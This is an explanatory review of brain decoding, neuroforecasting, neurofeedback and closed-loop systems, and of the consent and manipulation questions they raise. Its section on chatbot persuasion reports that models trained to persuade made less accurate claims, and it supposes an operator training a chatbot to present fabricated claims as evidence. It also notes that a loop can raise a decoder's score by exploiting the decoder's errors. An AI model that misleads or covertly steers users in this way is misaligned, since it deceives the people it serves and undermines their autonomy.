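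Both safeguards control what the software prints. The electrodes record inner speech whether or not the user has said the password, and anyone who holds the raw recording can run a decoder that doesn't require one. The protection therefore depends on how much control the user has over the recording and the software.

### Consent given before the decoder existed

RuxyTrace worked without the volunteers' physical involvement. The participants had given informed consent to a clinical trial, and Kunz and colleagues had then made the neural data needed to reproduce their findings available in a public archive. Another team could download the files and build its own decoder without meeting the participants. As Antipov notes, it still needed about a thousand recordings from the same person, but those already existed.

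Qwen did worse than the first model, so this case does not show a later model extracting more, but it does show how easily someone can try again with a better one. If the public files include the recordings from the thinking prompts, someone else could generate the text that the original researchers chose not to publish. The volunteers in Texas face the same problem, because the recordings of their hours of cooperative listening are public and only those of their resistance are private. Even if a participant withdraws from a study, nobody can recall the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

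Current practice mostly protects volunteers' identities. Participants in *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a large set of fMRI recordings made for training speech decoders, consented to data sharing, and anyone who wants the data must accept terms of use that forbid trying to identify or contact the volunteers or linking the recordings to their medical information. Such rules reduce the chance that a new decoder will expose a named person, but they do not specify what a researcher may decode from an unnamed one. Identities can also be hard to hide when all the volunteers come from one laboratory, as they did in Texas.

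*Seeing Without Seeing* suggests that consent forms state whether a model built from the data may be applied to imagined content. The image decoders it compares were trained on recordings of people who looked at pictures after consenting to a study of perception, but researchers now apply such decoders to imagination. By the same reasoning, a form could ask whether a model may be used to decode emotions and preferences, which a volunteer who agreed to hear stories may not have considered.

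A consent form cannot fully address cross-participant transfer. If Ben agrees to let a company use his recordings to help decode Anna, his consent affects her, but he cannot consent on her behalf.

### Recognition without consent

In these experiments, people resisted decoding by controlling their attention or inner speech. Other brain responses depend on neither, and the oldest attempts to exploit them tried to detect whether a person recognizes something.

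In a concealed-information test, an examiner shows a suspect a detail of a crime among similar false ones, such as the real weapon among five others. A meaningful or unexpected item tends to produce a larger voltage on the scalp, starting about a third of a second after it appears. Researchers call this the P300. The suspect does not have to answer any question, because the test measures whether the true detail stands out. An innocent person has no reason to react more to it than to the others, so it will produce the largest response by chance in about one question out of six. For four separate questions, the chance that it does so every time is:

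(1/6)⁴ = 1/1,296

This assumes that the details have not leaked to the public and that none of them stands out for some other reason. For example, a picture of a knife may alarm someone who was once attacked with one.

In the early 2010s, security researchers applied the same idea to cheap gaming headsets. They flashed pictures of bank cards, digits, faces and places on a screen, and used the size of the EEG response to guess facts such as a volunteer's bank or part of a PIN. The guesses were better than chance but often wrong. The volunteers watched the screen as instructed, but people also watch a screen when they play a game, so an app could mix such pictures with its ordinary content without asking users to do anything else.

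People can interfere even with tests of recognition. Laboratory volunteers have weakened concealed-information tests by giving the false items a secret meaning, for example by wiggling a toe whenever one appeared. They still recognized the true detail, but their response to it no longer stood out. Researchers have since redesigned the tests to make this harder. The method also requires the person to know that a test is under way and which items are false.

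### Whether a person can hide a feeling

Evaluative responses are more like recognition than inner speech. A person who sees a rotting meal does not choose to feel disgusted and usually cannot stop the feeling at will.

The Texas resistance tests measured whether a decoder could recover the words of a story, so they don't show whether thinking of something else would hide a feeling. A volunteer who named animals during a frightening passage may still have been frightened, and a decoder trained on fear might still have detected it. A direct test would be to scan people watching film clips, first normally and then while trying to hide their reactions, and check whether the decoder still tracked the ratings they gave afterwards. It should include a decoder trained on recordings of people trying to hide their reactions, since a real adversary would adapt.

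A person might avoid being decoded by looking away, recalling something sad during every advertisement, or reinterpreting an unpleasant picture, perhaps by telling themselves that the blood is paint. People who reinterpret often do feel better, and their brain responses change too, so this strategy hides the feeling by changing it. To hide dislike of a politician this way, a person would have to stop disliking the politician, whereas someone who names animals while listening to a story keeps their opinion of the story.

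Effort is the other difficulty, because nobody can resist all day. Suppose each exposure to a brand produces a faint response of size *s*, buried in noise of size σ, and a decoder averages *n* exposures. The signal stands out from the noise by:

s√n / σ

If the person successfully resists on a fraction *r* of the exposures, and those contribute nothing on average, the signal shrinks to (1 − r)s√n / σ. The decoder then needs 1/(1 − r)² times as many exposures to make up the loss. That is 4 times as many if the person resists half the time, and 25 times as many if they resist 80 per cent of the time.

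Needing 25 times as many exposures would probably be enough to protect a person in a scanner, where an hour costs hundreds of dollars. A headset worn daily for music or games could collect the extra exposures in a few weeks, although they would not cancel errors that recur every time.

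## Forecasting choices from a few scanned people or a simulated brain

A company that wants to know which of two advertisements will sell more can scan the brains of a few dozen volunteers and use their average response to forecast what everyone else will do, a method called neuroforecasting. It does not need brain data from any particular customer. Some developers now replace the volunteers with a computer model that predicts how a typical brain would respond.

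### Forecasting a market from a few dozen scans

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, tested neuroforecasting on Kickstarter, a website where strangers fund projects. They scanned 30 people who looked at 36 appeals for documentary films and decided whether to contribute to each. One decision, drawn at random, was carried out with real money. The appeals were still open during the scans, and 18 of the 36 eventually reached their targets.

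Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what the scanned people themselves chose. Only accumbens activity also forecast which films strangers would fund on the website; the volunteers' own choices and ratings did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 32 people.

It seems odd that brain activity could forecast other people's choices better than actual choices do. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain it by splitting the value of an option *o* to a person *i* into two parts:

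U_io = V_o + V_io

V_o is the part that most people share, and V_io is particular to that person. Suppose a film about chess interests most people a little, but Ben declines to fund it because he is short of money, while Anna contributes because her brother plays. Their choices reflect both parts. If the accumbens responds mainly to the shared part, its average over 30 people is a better guide to the public's choices. Volunteers' responses to the same project did agree more in the accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex (0.44 against 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement).

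To test the idea, the researchers reused scans from the crowdfunding work and a study of video viewing, then recruited people online to make the same kind of choices, 2,956 for the films and 992 for the videos. They also compared the quarter of the online group whose demographics best matched the scanned volunteers with the quarter that matched least. The table shows how much of the variation in popularity each forecast explained.

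| Online group | Volunteers' choices | Volunteers' brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

In the crowdfunding data, the volunteers' choices were most useful for forecasting the choices of people like them, while their brain activity worked about equally well for both quarters.

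The gain is easier to judge by how often a forecast picks the more popular of two random projects. A forecast that explains 10 per cent of the variation in popularity is right about 60 per cent of the time, and one that explains 31 per cent is right about 69 per cent of the time, assuming popularity follows a bell curve. For the videos, adding brain data raises the figure from about 50 per cent to about 66 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted and tested the forecasts on the same items. With 36 projects, two measurements unrelated to popularity would explain about 6 per cent of the variation by chance.

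The comparison is also a weak test, since the rival forecast came from the choices of only a few dozen people. A company could survey thousands of people online for much less than the scans cost. However, the online group's choices were a poor guide to the real market, correlating at only 0.12 with the films' actual funding and 0.24 with the videos' actual success, perhaps because of differences in timing and design. The 2025 results therefore concern an online panel's choices, unlike the 2017 results, which concern money that strangers gave.

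### Smaller gains and small samples

The result was weaker for food sales. For *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) scanned 22 customers of a restaurant chain while they looked at 78 dishes from a new menu, and obtained a year of sales figures. Activity in the ventral striatum had a correlation of 0.28 with sales, which explains about 8 per cent of the variation. A model that also included each dish's price and weight, the volunteers' choices and their survey answers explained 33 per cent. Most of that model's explanatory power probably came from information a restaurant can collect without a scanner.

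Forecasts can also change from one experiment to the next. For *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021), Stallen, Borg and Knutson scanned 34 people who watched the past prices of 14 unnamed stocks and decided each day whether to invest. Accumbens activity forecast whether a price would rise or fall the next day, and activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to arousal and uncertainty, forecast reversals. In a preregistered second experiment with 39 people and different stocks, insula activity again forecast reversals. The abstract does not report the same for the accumbens, which the crowdfunding forecasts depend on.

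Genevsky and colleagues estimate that scanning 20 to 25 people is enough to make a forecast. When they drew smaller groups at random from their data, the forecast based on activity in the nucleus accumbens became statistically significant at 14 people for crowdfunding and 23 for videos. But the data already contained the effect, so this test cannot show how often a new study of 25 people would find it.

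The number of items forecast matters as much as the number of people. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, a difference in EEG rhythms between the two sides of the forehead correlated at 0.66 with the money that business pitches raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. The reported p-values imply a sample of only about 14 pitches, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.20 and 0.88 for the EEG and between −0.09 and 0.80 for the viewers' predictions. These ranges overlap too much to show which predicted funding better.

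Researchers have also applied the method outside sales. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* compared brain responses to banner advertisements with how often people across the United States clicked on them, and found both ratings and brain data useful. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* used the similarity between viewers' brain responses to predict how persuasive people found ISIS propaganda videos. Someone could use the same measurements to choose the most effective recruitment video.

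### Models that predict the scan

Scanning 25 people for every draft of an advertisement is slow and expensive. An encoding model could replace these scans if it predicted the responses of people who had never been scanned. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a Meta model that does this for video, sound and text. Three existing AI models convert the pictures, soundtrack and words into lists of numbers. A transformer combines these over time and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain.

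The researchers trained TRIBE v2 on 25 people, most of whom had spent many hours in a scanner, and tested it on 695 others. Without any data from the new people, its predictions usually matched a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, the predictions' correlation with the average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the typical member. The predictions contain less noise and fewer personal quirks than a single scan.

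Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, built a much smaller model for speech alone. They trained it on six people watching the television series *Friends* and tested it on 324 people listening to stories. It predicted the average response in auditory and language regions better than TRIBE v2. The model adds two predictions together:

response of person *s* = shared response to the speech + personal deviation of *s*

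For someone with no recordings, the model uses the average deviation of its six training volunteers. Five minutes of a new person's fMRI data were enough to improve on that, with the largest gains in the higher language regions, where people differ most. Moussa and Toneva tested mainly English stories, so the model may do worse with conversation or other languages.

A good prediction of the average brain response may still lose the information that matters for emotion. Mohammed and colleagues tested this with EmoMind, their system for writing emotional captions from brain activity. They replaced the real scans with TRIBE v2's predictions for nine films and ran these through the emotion decoders of the same six volunteers.

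| Measure | Real scans | TRIBE v2's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Captions given another clip's emotion that still expressed the original clip's main emotion (leakage) | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Captions whose main emotion matched the one supplied | 39% | 27% |
| Captions with a match among the top five emotions | 77% | 50% |
| Agreement between how clips differ in the decoded emotions and in the captions | 0.64 | 0.17 |

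Mohammed and colleagues conclude from the low leakage that the emotion of each clip largely survived, while the structure between clips mostly did not. Low leakage is weak evidence that the emotion survived, because even captions written from meaningless numbers would leak only about 2.9 per cent of the time. Matches with the supplied emotion fell by about a third. The two columns also come from different material, short clips for the real scans and long films for TRIBE v2, which may explain part of the gap. If the loss of structure is real, it would hurt an advertiser most, since choosing the best of several drafts depends on the differences between them.

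### Whether a simulated brain forecasts behaviour

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested TRIBE directly. They used the model to predict how strongly the whole cortex would respond during each second of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, and compared this with the moments that viewers replayed most. After they removed the general tendency to replay openings, the correlation was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero and no better than using the loudness of the soundtrack. The predictions also did not track views or likes, but that part of the test was weak because every video was already popular.

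A more flexible program trained to predict replays from the simulated brain activity at first reached a correlation of 0.47. Sahu and Pandey then got the same correlation without the brain predictions, using only the average replay curve of the other videos. The program had learned that viewers replay similar points in most videos.

One reason for the failure may be that the released version of TRIBE covers only the cortical surface, so it leaves out the accumbens, the deep structure whose activity forecast the results in the crowdfunding experiments. The averaging that makes the model good at predicting a typical response may also remove the details that distinguish one moment from another.

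The model calculates a predicted response from the video, so the response also cannot contain anything that was not in the video. It could still help by emphasising the features that brains respond to. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested whether TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity or the visual features the model starts from better forecast how well people would remember short clips. On one set of 499 clips, the visual features did better (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.54), although Rodrigues had expected the opposite. On another set of 820, the predicted brain activity did better (0.42 against 0.37). Someone with a new kind of video would therefore not know in advance which to trust.

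### Tuning content to the model

An encoding model can also guide writing. A program proposes many versions of a text, uses the model to predict the brain's response to each, keeps the versions closest to a target and repeats. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to pick sentences predicted to raise or lower activity in the brain's language network. The sentences had the intended effect in new participants. The response depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, so a sentence that strongly activates this network need not be persuasive or even pleasant to read.

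*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) used a language model to write whole stories, with different paragraphs aimed at different brain regions. One version of the method pushed the language model's internal state in a chosen direction by an adjustable amount. A harder push generally increased the predicted activity, but the researchers had to balance this against how improbable the text became. Other researchers have generated images that maximise the predicted response of a region. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied a related technique to Meta's model to find out what each region responds to most strongly.

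Hobbyists and marketers soon began to use TRIBE v2 on ordinary content. In *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model*, a developer presents a free tool that scores the titles and openings of web pages, but says the scores are only directional. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* describes a free Windows app, launched in April 2026, that suggests which slow parts of a video to cut and compares versions. *Ad Brain Scorer* groups points on the brain's surface into seven categories and scores the predicted activity in each from 0 to 1. Reading such a score as emotion or attention is reverse inference, and it is weaker than usual because the activity is predicted rather than measured. TRIBE v2's licence forbids commercial use, as The Rundown AI notes, but anyone can download the model.

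Brainsuite, a company that scores advertisements before launch, reports that high-scoring ones cost 61 per cent less to show on Meta's platforms than low-scoring ones. This does not show that the score caused the saving, because better-known brands or more skilled designers may produce the high-scoring advertisements. The company describes its method as validated by neuroscience, but that does not mean the method predicts brain activity.

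Nobody appears to have published an experiment showing that content tuned to predicted brain responses changes what people buy, share or believe. A fair test would randomly assign people to see an original advertisement, a version edited with TRIBE v2, or a version edited with an ordinary tool. The third group is needed because cutting a dull passage may improve an advertisement even when the edit isn't based on brain predictions.

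Small effects would be hard for outsiders to detect. If tuning raised the share of viewers who buy from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent, it would add 10,000 sales among 10 million viewers, but a standard test would need about 315,000 viewers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. A large platform could easily run that test. It could also tune its content directly to clicks and purchases, so a simulated brain would be most useful to someone who lacks such data or has not yet launched.

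### Influence without a recording

Refusing a scan, thinking of something else or locking an implant with a password does not protect a person from an advertisement tuned on other people's brains. If nobody recorded the viewer, nobody needed her consent to a recording. If one of the 25 people whose scans trained TRIBE v2 withdrew, the model would probably change little, so the withdrawal would not help her much either.

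Anna's mental privacy is not at issue either, because the released model predicts an average viewer's response and its output reveals nothing about her in particular. The objection would have to be that the advertiser is steering her covertly.

Advertisers have long tested drafts on focus groups without asking the eventual audience for consent, and most people accept this. The case for treating brain-tuned content differently is strongest if the content works through responses that viewers cannot notice or report. The crowdfunding results give some support to that concern, because activity in the volunteers' accumbens forecast funding when their ratings did not. But a signal that forecasts a choice may not be a way to change it, and the model people now use to tune content does not include the accumbens.

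Tailoring content to Anna herself would make her consent relevant again, because a model would need her brain data or a substitute such as her viewing history. With RABBiT, scanning a person for five minutes while they listened to a story was enough to begin adjusting the predictions to them.

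## Experiments that change preferences and moods

Experiments have changed what people like, feel or believe, but nobody has shown that content tuned to a simulated brain changes what people want. In some experiments, researchers rewarded volunteers for producing a chosen brain pattern. In others, they stimulated the brain or used EEG to choose music and pictures. The largest experiments used conversations with chatbots and no brain data.

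### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Suppose Ben wants to buy Anna's car. If he gives her honest reasons to sell, such as the cost of the next repair, he is persuading her. If he threatens her until she has no acceptable way to refuse, he is coercing her. In both cases, she knows what is influencing her. If he gets their friends to mention car accidents all week, so that she grows anxious about driving and thinks selling was her own idea, he is manipulating her.

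Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. The weakness might be a bias that most people share or a passing state such as loneliness. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers and software that nudges workers, neither of which required brain data. An emotion decoder could make such targeting more precise by detecting when a person is vulnerable.

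Other philosophers reply that manipulation need not be hidden. A man may know that his mother is using guilt to make him visit and still be right to feel manipulated. If so, a company could not avoid manipulating customers just by telling them what it was doing. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) raises the possibility that digital influence can be manipulative without anyone planning it. If sad people listen to music for longer, for example, an app that learns to maximise listening time might keep them sad, although nobody at the company intended it.

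Steering is covert when the person neither knows how someone is influencing them nor has agreed to it. A listener may know that her earphones record EEG, but the steering is still covert if she doesn't know that the app uses the recordings to keep her listening and hasn't agreed to it. A doctor who treats a phobia at the patient's request is not steering covertly, even without explaining how the treatment works, because the patient has agreed to the change.

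### Training people to like a face

In decoded neurofeedback, researchers often do not tell the person what the rewarded brain pattern stands for. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used it to change how much volunteers in Kyoto liked particular faces. The experiment took five days, four of them in an fMRI scanner:

1. Each volunteer rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. The researchers picked 30 that the volunteer found neutral, 15 for training and 15 for comparison.
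2. The volunteer rated faces again in the scanner. The researchers fitted a decoder that estimated these ratings from the pattern of activity in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each half of the brain.
3. On each of the next three days, the volunteer repeatedly saw one of the training faces and then tried to make a green disk on the screen as large as possible by "somehow" regulating their brain activity. A larger disk earned a larger bonus.
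4. For 12 volunteers, the disk grew when the activity resembled their pattern for faces they liked. For another 12, it grew when the activity resembled their pattern for faces they disliked.
5. Twenty minutes after the last session, the volunteers rated the faces again.

Brain activity varies from moment to moment, so it sometimes resembles the target pattern by chance. When it does, the disk grows and the volunteer earns more, which makes the pattern more likely to recur. Each attempt follows one of the training faces, so the volunteer may come to associate that face with the pattern for liking or disliking.

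Ratings of the training faces rose in the group rewarded for the liking pattern and fell in the other group. Ratings of the comparison faces did not change significantly in either group. Six other volunteers saw the same images without neurofeedback, and their ratings of the training faces did not change significantly, so repeated exposure alone does not seem to explain the result. The two neurofeedback groups earned similar bonuses, which makes it unlikely that people just came to like faces that preceded a payment.

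The size of the effect can be calculated from the reported *t* statistics. Dividing each by the square root of the number of people gives the average change relative to how much the change varied between volunteers:

- liking: 4.78 / √12 ≈ 1.4
- disliking: 3.31 / √12 ≈ 1.0

Both effect sizes are large by the usual standard, which sets the threshold at 0.8. They mean that most volunteers' opinions shifted in the intended direction, but not necessarily by many points. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they find.

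The researchers gave both groups the same instructions and did not tell them the purpose of the training, what the disk meant or which way their preferences were meant to change. In interviews afterwards, no volunteer showed any understanding of what the disk measured. Even after the researchers explained it, volunteers guessed which group they had been in no better than chance, so they could not identify the direction in which their preferences had changed. They had consented to take part in research, but not specifically to a change in their preferences.

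This experiment is the most direct evidence that someone can use a decoded preference to change that preference. But the volunteers started with no strong feelings about the faces, and a test after 20 minutes cannot show whether the change lasted. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication, successful or failed. The method would also be a poor way to influence an unwilling person, who could refuse to enter the scanner or ignore the disk. A willing person would be easier to deceive about its purpose, since the volunteers worked hard for three days at a task whose meaning they didn't know.

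### Fear, confidence and failures of neurofeedback

Researchers have used the same approach to reduce fear. UCLA Health's *Analyzing brain patterns may help neuroscientists increase people's confidence, reduce fear* describes an experiment with 17 students in Japan who saw coloured patterns, two of which often came with a mild electric shock. The researchers then rewarded the students for producing the brain activity associated with one of those two colours, without showing it, and their fear response to that colour weakened. In a separate experiment, neurofeedback raised and lowered people's confidence in their judgments about what they saw, without changing how accurate the judgments were.

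The strongest test of the fear treatment is *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered trial in people who feared at least two kinds of animal. A computer chose one animal to treat and another as a comparison, and neither the patients nor the staff running the sessions knew which was which. After one, three or five sessions, the amygdala's response to the treated animal fell relative to its response to the comparison animal. The pandemic limited the analysis to 18 patients instead of the planned 30, so the trial was too small to show whether more sessions worked better.

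Cushing and colleagues trained the decoder on 22 people without the phobia, then used both groups' responses to other images to convert it to each patient's brain. Cross-participant transfer can therefore help to change a response as well as read one. The patients never had to look at the feared animal to calibrate the decoder, which is an advantage for anyone too frightened to look at a spider. It also means that they could not have worked out the target from the images they saw.

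During the sessions, patients thought about their families, did mental arithmetic or imagined riding a rollercoaster, and none reported thinking about either animal. They knew the training was meant to treat a phobia, so they had agreed to its general purpose.

A weaker amygdala response may not mean that a person feels less afraid. Cushing and colleagues predicted before the trial that patients' own ratings of fear would stay the same, because the ratings had not changed in an earlier study. Similarly, in *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception*, training changed brain rhythms related to touch but not how much pain people felt. A 2025 review of treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, describes two studies in which patients learned to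 lower a signal related to the amygdala, but those who controlled it better did not improve more.

Neurofeedback training sometimes fails to change the brain as intended. In *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation*, a 2026 paper, people who were supposed to reduce an EEG rhythm called alpha increased it instead. They felt about as much control over the feedback as people who received fake feedback. *Music in the loop*, a 2025 review, cites an analysis of 11 studies in which 16 to 57 per cent of participants, with an average of 38 per cent, did not respond to neurofeedback.

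Small studies without a control group can hide such failures. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that all four patients who tried decoded neurofeedback improved by at least 10 points on a standard severity scale. There were no untreated patients for comparison, so the improvement might have come from attention, expectation or time.

Cheaper equipment may eventually make such training easier to offer. *Improving interference control without conflict exposure* describes a double-blind experiment, published in December 2025, that used fNIRS instead of a scanner. It trained attention rather than liking or mood, with groups of 20 and 25 people learning to ignore distracting information. The group with properly trained decoders improved more than the group whose decoders had learned from too little data to work well.

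### Stimulating the brain

Stimulation acts on the brain directly, whereas neurofeedback works only if the person produces the target pattern. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil against the scalp sends magnetic pulses that make neurons beneath it fire. Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025), in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, cite an experiment on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the head. People enjoyed music more, and put a higher monetary value on it, after a sequence of pulses that excites this area than after one that inhibits it.

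The effects of a single session of magnetic stimulation usually fade within about an hour. The coil clicks loudly and taps the scalp, so the person would notice the stimulation but might not know its purpose. Drugs can have similar effects. Kondoh and colleagues cite a study in which people reported more pleasure and chills from music after taking a drug that increases dopamine signalling than after taking one that blocks it.

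Some implants detect brain activity linked to mood and stimulate the brain to change it. In 2021, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a woman whose severe depression had resisted other treatments. They recorded from several parts of her brain and found that a fast rhythm in her amygdala tracked her symptoms. They then implanted a device that detected this rhythm and responded with six seconds of weak electrical stimulation near the ventral striatum, up to 300 times a day, or about half an hour in total. Her symptoms eased within days, and the improvement lasted for months.

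This case shows that closed-loop stimulation can relieve depression in at least one person, but not how many others would benefit. The treatment required neurosurgery, weeks of individual testing and a patient who reported how she felt. Her consent protected her more than the technology did. A device that detects low mood and raises it could in principle deliver stimulation at other times, so the patient needs to know and control what triggers it.

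Focused ultrasound can reach deep brain structures without surgery by concentrating sound waves through the skull. In a 2025 trial, 29 patients with mood, anxiety or trauma-related disorders received 15 sessions over three weeks, aimed at the left amygdala. Their general distress fell by 0.77 standard deviations, a moderate to large improvement. However, the patients knew the treatment was real and there was no untreated group, so expectation may explain much of the change. In a separate test with fake ultrasound as a control, real ultrasound reduced activity in the left amygdala. The researchers used MRI to aim the beam, which a consumer headset could not do.

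### How far a chatbot can move opinions

To steer people with brain data, someone would have to do better than ordinary text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well text persuades people in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale.

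The conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on average, and by about 16 when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. A month later, more than a third of the initial effect remained. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

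Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added much less, raising its effect by less than one point. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) also reports that developers can train small, widely available models to be as persuasive as much larger ones. A campaign with a limited budget would therefore gain more from training its chatbot than from collecting data about voters.

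Personal data looked more useful in another 2025 experiment, in which 900 people debated online with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was clearly more persuasive than the humans. Without those facts, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment was much smaller than Hackenburg's and compared GPT-4 with human debaters.

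Neither experiment puts a strict limit on what brain data could add. Age and party affiliation stay the same during a conversation, whereas a brain signal might reveal when someone silently rejects an argument. But a chatbot already learns a good deal about that from the person's replies.

Experiments with a few dozen people could not detect a gain as small as the one from personal data. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study comparing a chatbot with and without EEG would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point gain. With 20 people in each group, the gain would have to be about 23 points for the same chance of detection.

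When the chatbot openly argues for a policy and gives accurate reasons, it is persuading the user without covert influence. But if its operator has trained it to present fabricated claims as evidence, the user does not know what is really influencing them, even though they can read every word.

### The closed loop

A closed-loop system would combine the techniques above. It would read a person's reaction, choose or generate something to change it, read the new reaction and adjust. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

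| Step | Shown in people? |
|---|---|
| Read a reaction from EEG while the person listens or looks | Yes, with frequent errors |
| Use the reading to choose or generate the next item | Yes |
| Change how people say they feel | Yes, briefly, with music and pictures |
| Change it more with EEG than without | Not established |
| Repeat the cycle to move a person towards a chosen mood | Tried in a pilot study |
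| Change an attitude, a purchase or a lasting preference | No published experiment as of early December 2026, as far as searches show |

The music experiment by Kondoh and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of a system with and without EEG. In it, 24 people wore earphones that recorded EEG while they listened to three songs that usually gave them chills and three that another participant had chosen. One model learned to predict a person's pleasure from the sound of a song, and another learned to tell from the EEG which kind of song was playing. The researchers then built four playlists from 7,225 hit songs, two to increase pleasure and two to reduce it. For one playlist in each pair, the system used the EEG recorded during each song to update its later choices. The table shows the results for the 20 people in the final analysis.

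| Playlist | Pleasure, from 0 to 100 | Chills |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to increase pleasure, with EEG | 69 | 10.5 |
| Meant to increase pleasure, without EEG | 60 | 9.5 |
| Meant to reduce pleasure, without EEG | 51 | 6.3 |
| Meant to reduce pleasure, with EEG | 49 | 4.9 |

People rated the EEG-guided playlist significantly higher than both playlists meant to reduce pleasure. They did not rate the playlist made without EEG significantly higher than both. But the relevant comparison is between the EEG-guided playlist and the one made without EEG (the first two rows), and that difference was not significant. It was 9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 22. An experiment would need about 70 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points. Keio University's press release *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026) nevertheless states that the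 results "conclusively demonstrated" the EEG-guided playlist's advantage over the others.

The EEG model may have learned something other than pleasure. It identified the kind of song correctly about 74 per cent of the time on data kept out of its training, but those data came from the same six songs as the training data. People know their own favourites better than a stranger's, so the model could have detected familiarity. The model's pleasure scores were higher for the EEG-guided playlist than for the one without EEG, but the listeners' own ratings did not differ significantly. A loop that chooses songs to raise a decoder's score can raise it by exploiting the decoder's errors, without increasing pleasure.

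Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, come closest to a complete loop, building on earlier work such as Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues' *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (2019). Their system estimates from EEG how pleasant and how aroused a listener feels. A language model looks up advice in a collection of material on music therapy and plans the tempo, loudness and instruments, and a music generator produces a ten-second clip. The system then reads the EEG again and sets its next target with this rule:

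next target = current state + α × (desired state − current state)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the music is meant to change the listener's mood. If the listener's valence, estimated from EEG, is 4 out of 9, the goal is 7 and α is 0.5, the target for the next piece is 5.5.

In the pilot study, each person tried the full system and three alternatives without knowing which was which. Valence rose by 0.22 with the full system, 0.18 with a playlist chosen by a human and 0.10 with music generated from text alone. Listeners rated the full system slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 against 4.01 out of 5). But the valence scores came from EEG, the same kind of reading that guided the music, so they cannot confirm that people felt better. On a standard dataset, the decoder distinguished pleasant from unpleasant states about 77 per cent of the time. A better test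 would include a condition in which the music followed another person's EEG, and would rely on listeners' own reports of how they felt.

Another loop worked on mood, using people's ratings rather than brain signals as feedback. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, asked ten people to rate how pleasant each picture made them feel, and a program used the ratings to choose and generate the next ones. Over ten rounds, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. EEG guided a different task, in which the program searched for pictures resembling one the person had memorised. Zhao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable Music2Emotion*, also found that AI-generated music could produce intended emotions in 20 people wearing a portable headband.

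Sometimes the loop adapts the content to the person without trying to change the person. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a decoder on ten people to tell from EEG whether a viewer was satisfied with a generated image. It was right about 81 per cent of the time. If the viewer seemed dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system generated a new image. With one image generator, the share of images that satisfied viewers rose from 65 to 92 per cent. Extra attempts could explain this gain, because the researchers compared the final images with the first ones, not with images revised equally often without EEG. If every new image had the same 65 per cent chance of satisfying the viewer, at least one of two would succeed 88 per cent of the time, and at least one of three 96 per cent.

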